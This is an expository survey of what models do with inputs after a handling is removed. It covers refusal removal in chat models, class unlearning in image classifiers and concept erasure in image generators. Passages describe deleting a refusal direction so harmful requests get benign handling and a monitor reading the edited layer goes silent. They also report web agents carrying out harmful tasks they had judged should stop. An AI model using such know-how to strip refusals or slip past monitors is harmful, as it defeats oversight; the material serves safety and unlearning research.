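# Where inputs go after a model's handling of them is removed

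## What it means to remove a model's handling of an input

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained to hold a conversation and to refuse some requests, such as those for help with something dangerous. Because refusal is learned, further changes to the model can remove it. Researchers do this on purpose to find out how refusal works, but it can also be a side effect of other training. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, trained three language models on flattering answers and found that the models then refused fewer harmful requests when the user pressed them to comply. In either case, the model still receives the request and has to do something with it. The question is what it does, and whether anything inside it still registers the request as harmful.

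The same question applies to other kinds of model. An image classifier that no longer names one of its classes still receives pictures of that class, and an image generator that can no longer draw an object still receives prompts for it. Three terms make these cases easier to compare. *Handling* is what a model does with a kind of input, such as naming a class, drawing an object, refusing or flagging. *Removal* is any change meant to stop one handling. The *destination* is the handling the input receives after the removal.

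### Why there is always a destination

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities must sum to one. A classifier does the same over its list of classes. Neither has a separate option for "no output", and even when a language model stops immediately, it does so by producing a token that has its own probability. If a removal lowers the probability of one output, the probability of others must therefore rise.

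*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) works out the simplest case. Suppose further training lowers the score of one target token and leaves the gaps between all the other scores unchanged. The other tokens then keep their proportions to one another, so as the target's probability *p*<sub>t</sub> goes to zero, the runner-up's probability rises from *p*<sub>s</sub> to *p*<sub>s</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>). If the target had 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3, the runner-up ends at 0.75. The runner-up is often a synonym, so much of the target's probability can move to a word with nearly the same meaning. This is only a baseline, because real training disturbs the other scores too.

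*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of making a small Llama model forget some of the facts it had learned about invented authors. The first, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted answers. Afterward, when asked about the professions of one author's parents, the model just repeated the word "always". The second, negative preference optimization, is a related but gentler method. Before the removal, when asked which language another author writes in, the model answered that she typically writes in English "to reach a global audience". Afterward it answered "She mainly writes in English." The model still gave the fact, but the probability of the original sentence had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, so the usual score would count the fact as forgotten.

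To check whether the second result was a fluke, Li and colleagues grouped the model's own alternative answers by likelihood and tracked each group's probability during the removal. Both methods at first raised the probability of the most likely alternatives, which were also the closest in meaning to the original. Gradient ascent then wrecked the model, while the gentler method left the probability on the paraphrases.

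How much probability a method removes from an output and where that probability goes are separate quantities. Wu and Lim (2026) measured both in *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, using a model that sorts bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request. They removed four of the kinds but left their names on the list of options, then compared three removal methods with a reference model retrained without the removed material. The methods took away 78%, 68% and 72% as much probability from the removed kinds as retraining did. Over the full set of probabilities, they closed 56%, 55% and 4% of the gap to the reference on the deleted examples. The third method removed about as much probability as the other two but sent it somewhere quite different.

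### Activations, directions and projection

Between input and output, a model computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, one layer after another. A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Much research on how models work internally assumes that a property of the input corresponds to a *direction* in that space, a line along which the property varies. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as a point that lies more or less far along thousands of such directions at once. Its *projection* onto a direction is how far it lies along that direction, leaving out all the others, much as a shadow on a wall shows an object's height but not its depth.

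A common way to find a direction is to collect inputs with a property and inputs without it, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, write the deletion of that direction as

*h*′ = *h* − ⟨*h*, *s*⟩ *s*

where *h* is the activation, *s* the direction scaled to length one, and ⟨*h*, *s*⟩ the projection. The formula measures how far the activation lies along the line and takes exactly that much away. Everything at right angles to *s* stays put. Every input now has the value zero along *s*, whatever it had before.

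Deletion sets an activation's position on the harm line to zero, which may not be the neutral value. If harmless inputs normally sit somewhere else on that line, deletion moves them too. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the plain formula is the smallest edit of its kind that breaks the linear link between activation and property, provided the activations are centred on zero, have equal spread in every dimension, and have no correlation between dimensions. Otherwise the formula needs a correction. They also point out that subtracting the projection twice, rather than once, turns the activation into its mirror image, which replaces the property with its opposite.

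The idea that models represent properties as directions works often enough to be useful, but Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list clear exceptions in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Results also depend on the property chosen. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a simple linear reader told black pieces from white with 62–75% accuracy, and "mine" from "yours" with 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is definite only for a given model, layer, property and set of test inputs.

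Deleting one feature's direction can also damage other features whose directions overlap with it. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a small network that represents sixteen features in four dimensions, and gave two of them opposite directions along one line. Deleting the second feature's direction also deleted the first feature, and the network's error on the first rose from 0.020 to 0.046. If two directions overlap only partly, deleting the second leaves a fraction 1 − *ρ*² of the first feature's squared length, where *ρ* is the cosine of the angle between them.

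### Kinds of removal

People can try to remove a model's handling of an input in three ways. They can leave material out of the training data and train again. They can change the weights, the numbers that training sets, usually with a short further round of training. Or they can delete a direction from the activations while the model runs. The last two methods overlap, since the same deletion can often be built permanently into the weights.

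*Unlearning* is the common, loose name for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain data, knowledge or behaviour. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term covers too much, and sort the methods by aim. Some methods only lower the probability of given answers, so the arithmetic above determines where the input goes. Others specify the destination. Scrambling methods aim for confusion, editing methods write in a replacement fact, and refusal training teaches the model to reply that it does not know. Filters around the model block its outputs without changing its weights.

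Under another definition, the right handling of an input is whatever a model retrained without the material does with it, which can be surprising. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that go by the same name. *Untraining* undoes the effect of particular examples, the *forget set*. *Unlearning*, in the paper's stricter sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent, including instances outside the forget set. The paper illustrates this with a model that has learned to label shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still labels the two circles correctly because it has learned from many other circles, and it fails only on the star, which is rare. After unlearning, it fails on every circle and star. If the forget set contains only typical examples,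 perfect untraining may change nothing.

(The two papers want the word for opposite things. Yoon and colleagues would keep "machine unlearning" for exactly what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining.)

Removing a few refusals from the training data would presumably leave a model that refuses much as before. Removing refusal as a behaviour is unlearning in the strict sense, where the standard is a model that never saw any example of it. That standard exists only if someone could in principle identify all the relevant examples. This is plausible for refusal, since developers teach it largely with examples written for the purpose. It is much less plausible for the ability to tell that a request is harmful, which a model could learn from ordinary text almost anywhere.

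In safety work, the stated goal of a removal often doesn't specify what the model should do instead with the affected inputs. For example, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines success as a system that no longer shows the unwanted knowledge or behaviour and performs as before on unrelated tasks. Barez and colleagues also warn that knowledge inside a model is so entangled that the side effects of a removal are hard to predict.

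### Recognition and response

*Recognition* means that the model internally registers a request or text as harmful, whatever it then does. *Response* is its outward behavior, such as refusing, answering or producing nonsense. A model can recognize harm and still comply, so its response alone doesn't show whether it recognized the harm.

The small network of Samanta and colleagues shows why it is unsafe to assume that a network has lost information because its output is silent. They trained the network to stop reporting one feature, and its output for that feature went almost silent. The output's score for telling inputs with the feature from inputs without it was 0.505, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then restored a single number, a constant that the network adds before the output's threshold, and the score rose to 0.815 because the information was still present below the threshold.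 The earlier layer could not change in this version, so the information was bound to survive there. When they let that layer train at full speed too, the output was just as silent, but the same repair achieved nothing (0.501). A simple reader of the network's internal state also fell to near guessing, although more flexible readers still found traces.

Large models can recognize that a task is harmful and still carry it out, even when nothing has been removed from them. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. When shown the pages of a harmful task and asked whether to go ahead, agents that reason before answering said to stop in 90–97% of cases, compared with 9–15% for harmless versions of the same tasks. When allowed to act on those pages, the same agents carried out 18–51% of the harms, and they had said to stop in 81–89% of the cases they carried out. In chat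 models, *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) finds that the share of cases where a model correctly identifies a harm and gives guidance anyway ranges from 4% for trafficking to 79% for surveillance. *HARC* (2026) adds internal evidence by measuring harmfulness and refusal as separate directions.

However, a verdict given on request is weaker evidence of recognition than it seems. *SEAM* asked agents for a verdict at the moment of confirming. They said stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the fact that revealed the harm was on the current page, but in only 2–14% when they had read it several screens earlier. An agent may therefore be able to recognise a harm but fail to do so when it is about to confirm. Wang and colleagues treat the idea that a model knows a request is harmful and answers to please the user as a hypothesis until someone measures recognition separately.

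For a request that the model used to refuse, there are then four outcomes:

- The model still refuses, because the removal failed or because something else also triggers refusal.
- It answers, while its internal state or a monitor (a separate check that reads the text or the activations) still marks the request as harmful.
- It answers normally and neither its internal state nor a monitor marks the request as harmful. This is *benign handling*.
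- It produces nonsense.

A test that counts only refusals does not distinguish between the last three. Even someone reading the answers cannot tell whether the model recognised the request. Nonsense needs a separate count because it can be mistaken for success, as the string of "always" was when it got a forgetting score of zero.

### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a model's activations have three coordinates: topic, harm and refusal. A harmful request has the values 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. A harmless request on the same topic has 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The model refuses when refusal exceeds 0.5, and a monitor flags the request when harm exceeds 0.5. The model computes refusal in a later layer by copying the value of harm.

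| Request and edit | Topic | Harm | Refusal | Response | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no edit | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | answers | silent |
| Harmful, no edit | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | refuses | flags |
| Harmful, refusal set to zero | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | answers | flags |
| Harmful, harm set to zero after the copying | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | refuses | silent |
| Harmful, harm set to zero before the copying | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | answers | silent |

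Setting refusal to zero changes the response but not the model's recognition of harm. The model answers, the monitor still flags the request, and the distance between the harmful and harmless requests falls only from 1.13 to 0.81. Setting harm to zero early removes both recognition and refusal, because refusal is copied from harm, and the distance falls to 0.14. If the edit also applies to the harmless request, as it would in a real deletion, both requests end up at (0.8, 0, 0), and no later part of the model can tell them apart. The harmful request then receives benign handling, provided that the monitor reads the edited coordinate. A monitor that reads the text or an earlier layer would still flag it.

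This toy model cannot produce nonsense, because its rule returns an answer for any refusal value up to 0.5, even −40. The later layers of a real model have never processed such a value and may respond to it unpredictably. A real model may also represent harm in several places, along directions that overlap with those for topic, and may refuse for more than one reason. The example shows only which outcomes are possible, so the cases that follow, beginning with image classifiers, describe what happens in real models.

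## Deleting a class from an image classifier

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so after someone deletes a label, we can count how many of its images go to each remaining label. Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023) illustrate this in *Deep Unlearning* with a toy classifier that sorts points on a plane into four classes, whose regions together cover the whole plane. When they remove one class, the closest remaining classes take over its region.

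Much the same happens with photographs. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) trained a network from scratch without the automobiles in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, including truck, ship and frog. When they then showed it automobiles, it called most of them trucks. The labels were more varied with CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. A model that had unlearned willow trees called 25% of them palm trees, 17% forest and 14% oak trees, and gave the remaining 44% other labels.

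Tests of unlearning have mostly ignored these destinations and checked only whether the model still outputs "automobile". That check is easy to pass. On CIFAR-10, most of the removal methods that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared reduced accuracy on the deleted class to exactly zero, as retraining does. But the methods differed widely in how the resulting models classified those images instead.

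### The nearest-class test

To measure that difference, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues ask how often images of the deleted class pass for members of its nearest neighbour. For automobiles, the test works like this:

1. Train three models from scratch without automobiles.
2. Choose a remaining class, such as truck. Record each model's truck score (the raw number that it later converts into a probability) for test images of all nine remaining classes. Then fit a simple yes-or-no rule that separates the scores of real trucks from the scores of everything else. The rule sees only one number per image, so it is in effect a cut-off.
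3. Show the models the automobile test images, and count the share whose truck score falls on the truck side of the cut-off.
4. Repeat this for the other eight classes and average over the three models. The class with the largest share is the nearest neighbour, which for automobiles is truck.
5. Take the model that has unlearned automobiles, fit a new cut-off to its own truck scores, and count how many automobiles pass.

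In the retrained models, 90.10% of automobile test images pass, meaning that their truck score looks like a real truck's. This can differ from the share labeled "truck", because the label goes to the highest score, and a car's truck score can be its highest but still too low to pass. The goal is to match the retrained models, so a higher percentage is not always better.

| Model | Automobile as truck | Handwritten 8 as 3 | Beaver as shrew |
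|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 90.10% | 74.61% | 74.87% |
| Further training on the remaining classes only | 76.65% | 58.67% | 56.76% |
| Method of Kodge and colleagues | 52.23% | 49.56% | 39.18% |
| SalUn | 6.51% | 7.39% | 6.53% |
| Tilted reweighting | 83.63% | 71.25% | 71.42% |

SalUn, a widely used method, trains the model on images of the deleted class with random wrong labels and changes only the weights that seem to matter most for that class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose their own method, tilted reweighting.

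The SalUn model, with a result of 6.51%, must have learned about automobiles at some point, because a model that had never seen them would treat them much like trucks. The paper therefore presents the test as an attack on privacy. An attacker does not need the original training data, since a second experiment revealed the gap using a single reference model trained on separate images. In that experiment, 83.1% of automobiles passed in the reference model and 2.11% passed after SalUn.

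SalUn's figure is presumably low because it uses random labels, which favour truck no more than frog. But the deleted images still don't spread evenly across the other classes. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) ran three versions of SalUn on CIFAR-10. One changed the weights that SalUn selects, another changed a random selection of the same size, and the third could change every weight. For each of the ten classes, the deleted images' most common wrong label was the same in all three versions. They conclude that where the images go depends mainly on how the network has already arranged the classes, and much less on which weights the removal changes.

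This is compatible with the 6.51%. The images may get a neighbouring class's label but score well below that class's real members, or their most common label may differ from the one retraining would give them.

### Predicting the destination

Retraining a large model for every deletion is expensive, so it would help to work out from the original model what a retrained one would do. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues do this in two steps. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the original model gives to label *y* for some image, and let *f* be the deleted label. The first step uses the same baseline arithmetic as for a language model's words, in which the other labels keep their proportions:

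*p̃*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) / (1 − *p*(*f*)), for every label *y* other than *f*

This is wrong for automobiles, because retrained models favour truck much more strongly. A likely reason is that the original model learned to give automobiles a low truck score in order to tell the two apart, and a model trained without automobiles doesn't learn this.

The second step corrects for this by tilting the probabilities toward labels that resemble the deleted one:

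*q*(*y*) = *p̃*(*y*) exp(*β s*<sub>y</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> *p̃*(*j*) exp(*β s*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *s*<sub>y</sub> is the similarity between label *y* and the deleted label, *β* is the strength of the tilt, and the sum runs over all remaining labels *j*. If *β* is zero, the formula changes nothing. An invented example with a tilt strength of 2 shows both steps for one photograph of a car:

| Label | Original | Renormalised | Similarity to automobile | Tilted |
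|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 0.90 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Truck | 0.06 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Ship | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Frog | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |

The tilt multiplies truck's 0.60 by exp(2), or about 7.39, which gives 4.43. Ship becomes 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82, and frog stays at 0.10. Dividing each by their sum, 5.35, gives the last column. The tilt raises truck from twice as likely as ship to more than five times as likely.

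The tilt raises the average similarity of the predicted label to automobile, weighted by probability, from 0.75 to 0.91. Many sets of probabilities would have an average of 0.91, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove that the tilted set is the closest of them to the original model's probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. This is a reason to choose the formula over other ways of favouring truck. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, a tilt that is not too strong brings the result closer to the retrained model than renormalising alone does.

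In practice, the researchers take similarities from the weights of the network's final layer, then train the model briefly with *q* as the target for the deleted images and ordinary labels for the rest. In one set of runs, a model trained toward the renormalised probabilities alone classified 47.2% of automobiles as trucks. A tilt strength of 10 raised this to 82.1%, and a strength of 20 raised it to 98.6%, which the paper describes as even stronger protection. But models retrained without automobiles classified only 90.1% of them as trucks, so the model with a tilt strength of 20 treated automobiles as *more* truck-like than a model that had never seen one. At that strength, accuracy on the remaining classes also fell from 94% to 78%.

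They tried giving each photograph its own similarities too, so that a van and a sports car could lean toward different labels. That did worse (65.6%), apparently because retrained models treat all photographs in the class much the same way.

Even the tilted model doesn't perfectly match a retrained one. A stronger attack, which learns to tell the predictions of unlearned models from those of retrained models, was right 71% of the time for the tilted model and 97.5% of the time for SalUn. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

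### Detecting reassigned images

The owner of a classifier may want to detect images of the deleted class, if only to avoid acting on the wrong label. One possible clue is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the label it chooses. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) measured confidence on CIFAR-10 after a removal method called Bad Teacher. Confidence averaged 0.963 for correctly labelled images of the remaining classes and 0.261 for images of the deleted class. Flagging images with confidence below, say, 0.5 would probably catch most of the deleted class and would need no examples of it. It would also flag unusual images of the remaining classes, such as odd-looking trucks and frogs.

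This result covers only Bad Teacher, which encourages low confidence by training the model to imitate an incompetent network whenever it sees the deleted class. Tilted reweighting would train the model toward a confidence of 0.83 in the invented example, which would not trigger the same alarm. Retrained models may also be hard to detect this way, since they give most automobiles a truck score that would be normal for a real truck.

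Habbati and colleagues measured how distinctly images of a deleted class cluster in the model's internal activations. They used the silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when members of a group lie close to one another and far from other groups. After SalUn, the deleted CIFAR-10 classes had an average silhouette of 0.62, about the same as before the removal, compared with −0.09 in models retrained without the class. So images of the deleted class still formed a compact cluster, although the model no longer predicted that class.

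Such a cluster makes the images easy to find. Habbati and colleagues averaged the activations of five images from the deleted class and used the average to recognise others. This identified 93.2% of the remaining test images of the class after SalUn, compared with 41.5% in retrained models and 25.5% in an untrained network. A monitor that reads the activations could therefore spot most of the reassigned images from only five examples, though the figure doesn't account for false alarms. On CIFAR-100, where many classes look alike, the same technique found 25.5% after SalUn, no more than in a retrained model.

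Some methods do break up the cluster. Dehghani and colleagues compared Bad Teacher with a method that runs training in reverse on the deleted images while training normally on the rest. When the deleted class was horses, Bad Teacher left the horse images in a tight group, while the other method scattered them among the remaining classes. The researchers then tried to restore the class without using any images. They generated random points in the space of activations, picked those the model classified with the least confidence, labelled them "horse", and retrained only the final layer. Accuracy on real horse images rose from 0% to 99.8% after Bad Teacher, but only from 0.1% to 11.0% after the other method.

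A class can be detectable in a model's activations even if the model was never trained on it, so detecting a class doesn't show that the model remembers it. In *Forgotten but Recognizable*, Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) retrained models without certain classes, then trained a simple linear classifier on the models' activations, using labelled examples of every class. On CIFAR-100, the classifier recognised 75.50% of the images from the classes left out of retraining, compared with 4.61% for an untrained network. It worked better on more accurate models. A network that can tell many objects apart has evidently learned features that also distinguish objects not in its training data.

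Even after perfect retraining, someone with access to the activations and enough labelled examples can often pick out a deleted class. This is useful for detection, but it is a problem for a service such as face recognition that deletes a person on request and still shares its activations with customers. A customer with photographs of that person could train a classifier to recognise them.

Cai and colleagues therefore propose making the images hard to find by editing the activations that the service releases, without changing the model's weights. Their method moves each image of a deleted class to a randomly chosen remaining class, so it sets the destination itself, as methods for image generators often do. The moved images have to match both the centre and the spread of the class they join, because matching only the centres left them detectable. In the version that stores these statistics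 for every class before the deletion, detectors trained to find the moved images did little better than chance.

Someone who wants to hide that a class was ever in the training data needs its images to blend in with the class the model now assigns them to. Blending in also makes these misclassified images harder to catch, so a crude removal method such as SalUn may provide a better basis for monitoring than retraining.

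### When perfect removal is unwelcome

Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, point out that even perfect unlearning, meaning retraining from scratch, can change a model's behaviour in ways its owner does not want. The retrained model has less data to learn from, and a hostile user could request the deletions that do the most damage. The owner may be unable to refuse, for example if privacy law gives people the right to have their data removed.

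Their own experiments give this argument only limited support. When they deleted up to 30% of the training images at random and retrained from scratch, accuracy barely fell. Approximate methods did the serious damage. One of them, which adds noise to the weights, reduced a CIFAR-10 model to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, after just 5% of the images were deleted. But all of these experiments deleted scattered images rather than a whole class.

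Deleting a whole class makes the argument much stronger. Suppose a toll operator has to stop using its pictures of cars, so it retrains its camera's classifier without them. The next day, 1,000 cars and 100 trucks drive past. The classifier labels all the trucks correctly but also labels 900 of the cars as trucks. It therefore counts 1,000 trucks, and the operator charges the 900 mislabeled cars the truck rate. By the usual standard, the unlearning is perfect. Accuracy on the remaining classes would not reveal the problem either, because it excludes cars. In experiments by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, that accuracy was 94.74% before the deletion and 94.83% after retraining.

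Jasiorski and colleagues suggest a remedy called healing, in which the owner replaces each deleted image with a similar one from a reserve and trains the model a little more. In one test, they removed 25 pictures of deer with the noise-based method, and accuracy fell from 91.51% to 66.76% in a representative run. Healing brought it back to 91.41%, slightly above the 90.97% of a model retrained without the 25 pictures. Much of the recovery came from further training on the remaining images, and the replacements helped in some settings but not in others.

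Healing makes sense if the problem is with particular photographs, for instance because someone has withdrawn permission to use them. If the aim is to remove the class itself, replacing the deleted automobile photographs with other automobile photographs would teach the model the class again. The toll operator could instead keep a separate car detector, if the deletion request allows it to keep the examples the detector needs.

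### No label for refusing

An ordinary classifier like the ones above can respond to an image only by naming a class on its list. After "automobile" is deleted, the classifier assigns images of automobiles to another class. In a chat model, refusal is a type of response that can apply to many topics. The model may refuse some requests about poisons, burglary and fraud, and answer others about the same subjects. A model that no longer refuses a question about poisons can still answer it as a question about poisons, without treating it as a question about a neighbouring subject.

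A classifier with an extra label for "none of these" would be a closer analogy to a model that refuses requests. If its developers deleted that label, the classifier would have to assign every image it used to reject to one of the object classes. But the label would mean only that an image fits none of the other classes, while a refusal can depend on recognising exactly what the request is for.

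## Erasing a concept from an image generator

A classifier assigns images of a removed class to whichever remaining class scores highest. With an image generator, the designer usually chooses what it draws in place of an erased concept. To stop a generator from drawing English springer spaniels, for example, a designer can train it to respond to "English springer" as it already responds to "Clumber spaniel", a similar breed. Clumber spaniel is then the *anchor concept*.

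### From prompt to picture

Most of the experiments below use Stable Diffusion, an openly available family of text-to-image diffusion models. During training, a diffusion model receives pictures mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a little of the noise it predicts, often about 50 times. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into lists of numbers that feed into every prediction, so each step moves the picture toward what the prompt describes.

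An image generator produces a picture whatever the prompt. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that even a random string of letters produces a coherent one. A model that draws something else when prompted with "English springer" may therefore have lost the concept, or may still be able to draw it.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the usual training objective as a sum of two terms, which training makes as small as possible:

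‖*ε*′(*e*) − *ε*(*a*)‖² + ‖*ε*′(*n*) − *ε*(*n*)‖²

Here *ε* is the original model's noise prediction, *ε*′ is the edited model's, *e* is the erased concept, *a* is the anchor, and *n* is a neutral prompt. The first term pulls the edited model's prediction for the erased concept toward the original model's prediction for the anchor. The second term keeps the output for the neutral prompt from changing. Many methods use the same anchor for every erased concept, often "a photo" or an empty prompt.

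To judge the result, we need to know whether the model still draws the erased concept, how well it draws other concepts, and what it now draws in place of the erased one. A method can succeed on the first measure and fail on the second. Bui and colleagues erased 25 concepts at once with Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which calculates new weights directly instead of training. None of the 25 appeared in the new pictures. But when the model was asked to draw 75 other concepts, the share of pictures in which a classifier could find the requested object fell from 96.8% to 0.1%.

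### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Bui and colleagues built a test called NetFive to map the damage from erasing a single concept. It has 25 concepts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. After each erasure, they generated 500 images per concept and counted how often an image classifier included the right name in its top five guesses.

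Erasing "English springer" with an empty prompt as the anchor reduced that breed's score to zero. The other four breeds' scores also dropped sharply, while those of most vehicles, instruments and buildings hardly changed. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), whose scores fell whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model drew these two recognisably only about 60% of the time. Erasing one concept could also hurt a second more than erasing the second hurt the first.

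The pattern held in a later version of Stable Diffusion. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity also left the 25 concepts largely intact, apart from the same two weak ones. However, when the researchers measured the classifier's confidence instead of its top five guesses, they found faint effects further from the erased concept, so only the strong damage is local.

Why does a neighbour change at all, when the objective can include a term for holding it fixed? Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, answer this for methods like UCE, which edit only the matrices that read the text encoder's output. Let *W* be the original matrix, *c* the encoding of the erased concept, and *a* that of the anchor. The calculation looks for a new matrix that sends *c* to *Wa* and each protected concept *p* to its old output *Wp*, with the smallest total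 squared error. For one erased concept, the solution changes the output for any *p* by

(*c*ᵀ*N*⁻¹*p*) (*Wa* − *Wc*), where *N* = *cc*ᵀ + Σ *pp*ᵀ

and the sum runs over the protected concepts. The second bracket is the step from the old output to the anchor's. The first is a single number that measures how much *p* overlaps with *c*, after allowing for the other concepts. Every concept that overlaps with the erased one therefore takes part of the same step. Their theorem puts a floor under this: if *p*'s overlap is at least *λ* times the overlap of *c* with itself, then *p* moves at least *λ* times as far as *c*.

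As an invented example, suppose encodings have only two coordinates, with English springer at (1, 0), another spaniel at (0.8, 0.6) and French horn at (0, 1). If we erase the springer and protect the other two, the springer's output moves 68% of the way to the anchor's. The other spaniel's output moves in the same direction by 40% of that full distance, and the horn's moves by 24% of it in the opposite direction. A matrix acting on two coordinates can't meet all three requirements, so the best solution misses each of them. Real encodings have hundreds of coordinates, but there are far more concepts than coordinates.

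Zhang and colleagues protect a list of concepts by allowing only changes that have exactly zero effect on them. This works for the concepts on the list, but a designer can't list every concept.

A larger test found much wider damage than NetFive did. Saha, Saha and colleagues built the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark from 79 everyday objects in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025). Each object appears alone and with every combination of up to three attributes (a size, a colour and a material), which makes 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. They tested six erasure methods, generating four images per prompt. When prompted for concepts that should have survived the erasure, the original model drew the right thing 92% of the time, compared with 53–67% for the edited models.

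Concepts close to the erased one did worst. The paper gives figures for four methods of erasing "cup". All four reduced cups to about 10% or less, but they also reduced wine glasses from over 90% to between 41% and 48%.

Part of the gap between the two tests may come from the prompts. NetFive's prompts only name an object, such as "oboe" or "school bus", while most prompts in the newer benchmark describe something like a small blue rubber cup. If erasure first damages concepts that a model draws poorly, as the oboe and bell cote results suggest, then unusual combinations should be easily damaged too.

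### Choosing an anchor

Bui and colleagues next kept the erased concept fixed and varied the anchor. For one concept in each group, they tried a synonym, two close relatives, the broader category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt.

The synonym did the least damage to other concepts, but it also erased the least, since a "waste collection vehicle" looks just like a garbage truck. The unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The broader category, such as "dog" for English springer, still harmed related breeds. Apart from the synonym, a close relative preserved the most in all five groups, such as Clumber spaniel for English springer or moving van for garbage truck. This makes sense if turning one spaniel into another takes a smaller change to the weights than turning it into nothing in particular.

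An anchor should be related to the erased concept but not a synonym for it. Bui and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for anchors during training, favouring candidates that make both terms of the objective large. A large first term rules out synonyms, whose output is already close to that of the erased concept, and a large second term picks out concepts that the edit disturbs, which tend to be related to the erased one.

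The erased objects were missing from the classifier's top five guesses in 93.5% of images when the candidates came from ImageNet's list of classes, but in only 41.8% when ChatGPT supplied 100 lookalikes for each object. For "church", the search had selected "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". The generator still produced other objects about equally well in both cases.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SELECT*, recommend what they call siblings, concepts in the same category that exclude each other, as a cat excludes a dog. They compared siblings with fixed anchors on nine objects, using an editing method called SPEED:

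| Anchor | Erased object still appears | Appears when prompted by a synonym | Neighbours drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% |
| General, such as "sky" | 35.6% | 44.1% | 91.6% |
| Chosen sibling | 0.5% | 7.6% | 92.5% |

The sibling version also added other siblings to the protected concepts, so the last column reflects more than the choice of anchor. In the first column, an empty anchor left the object visible in almost half of the images, though it erased English springers completely in Bui and colleagues' test. The methods differ, so an anchor that works with one may fail with another.

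The choice of anchor seems to matter most for broad concepts. With the empty prompt as the anchor, erasing "dog" still left dogs in 97.5% of images, while erasing "corgi" left corgis in only 17.5%. A possible reason comes from the *SELECT* experiments on 300 concepts, where those whose erasure depended on many of the model's layers, rather than a few, tended to be more sensitive to the choice of anchor.

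### Erased concepts that come back

Most of these figures come from prompts that name the erased concept or a synonym. After erasing a category such as "vehicle", Saha and colleagues also asked for its members, such as a car or a red car, and checked whether a vehicle appeared. In six categories (vehicles, outdoor objects, animals, food, furniture and appliances), the erased category still appeared in at least 87% of images for every method, compared with 91–97% for the original model, so erasing a category had little effect on its members. The rate for kitchen items fell further, from 95% to between 59% and 66%.

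The results were similar for more specific versions of a concept. For example, all the methods stopped the model from drawing "a bird" but still let it draw a red bird.

Someone who erases a category of images for safety reasons wants the images gone, whatever word leads to them. Redirecting only the word "vehicle" doesn't achieve that, though it is arguably what the designer asked for, because the edit doesn't cover "car". Listing the variants helps only if the method erases them one by one. When Saha and colleagues erased "couch" and all its variants together, couches still appeared. Erasing the variants in sequence worked much better, though two methods still produced couch-like objects.

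A prompt can bring back an erased concept without naming it or any kind of it. After erasing "blood", Zhang and colleagues found in *SELECT* that associated words, such as "wound" and "stain", could bring back red stains. An anchor changes how the model responds to a word, but the model has also learned what usually appears in pictures with the thing that word names.

### Where erased prompts land

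A picture can lack the erased concept without showing the anchor. In *STAGE*, Dziekan, Spurek and Malarz (2026) measured this directly for a model that generates three-dimensional objects from text. They erased five shapes, five materials and five objects, one at a time. Each had an anchor of the same kind. For example, the anchor for "car" was "cat", and the anchor for "chair" was "teddy bear".

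Their *redirect rate* works as follows:

1. Collect 30 prompts for the concept that the original model reliably gets right.
2. Erase the concept and generate from the same prompts again.
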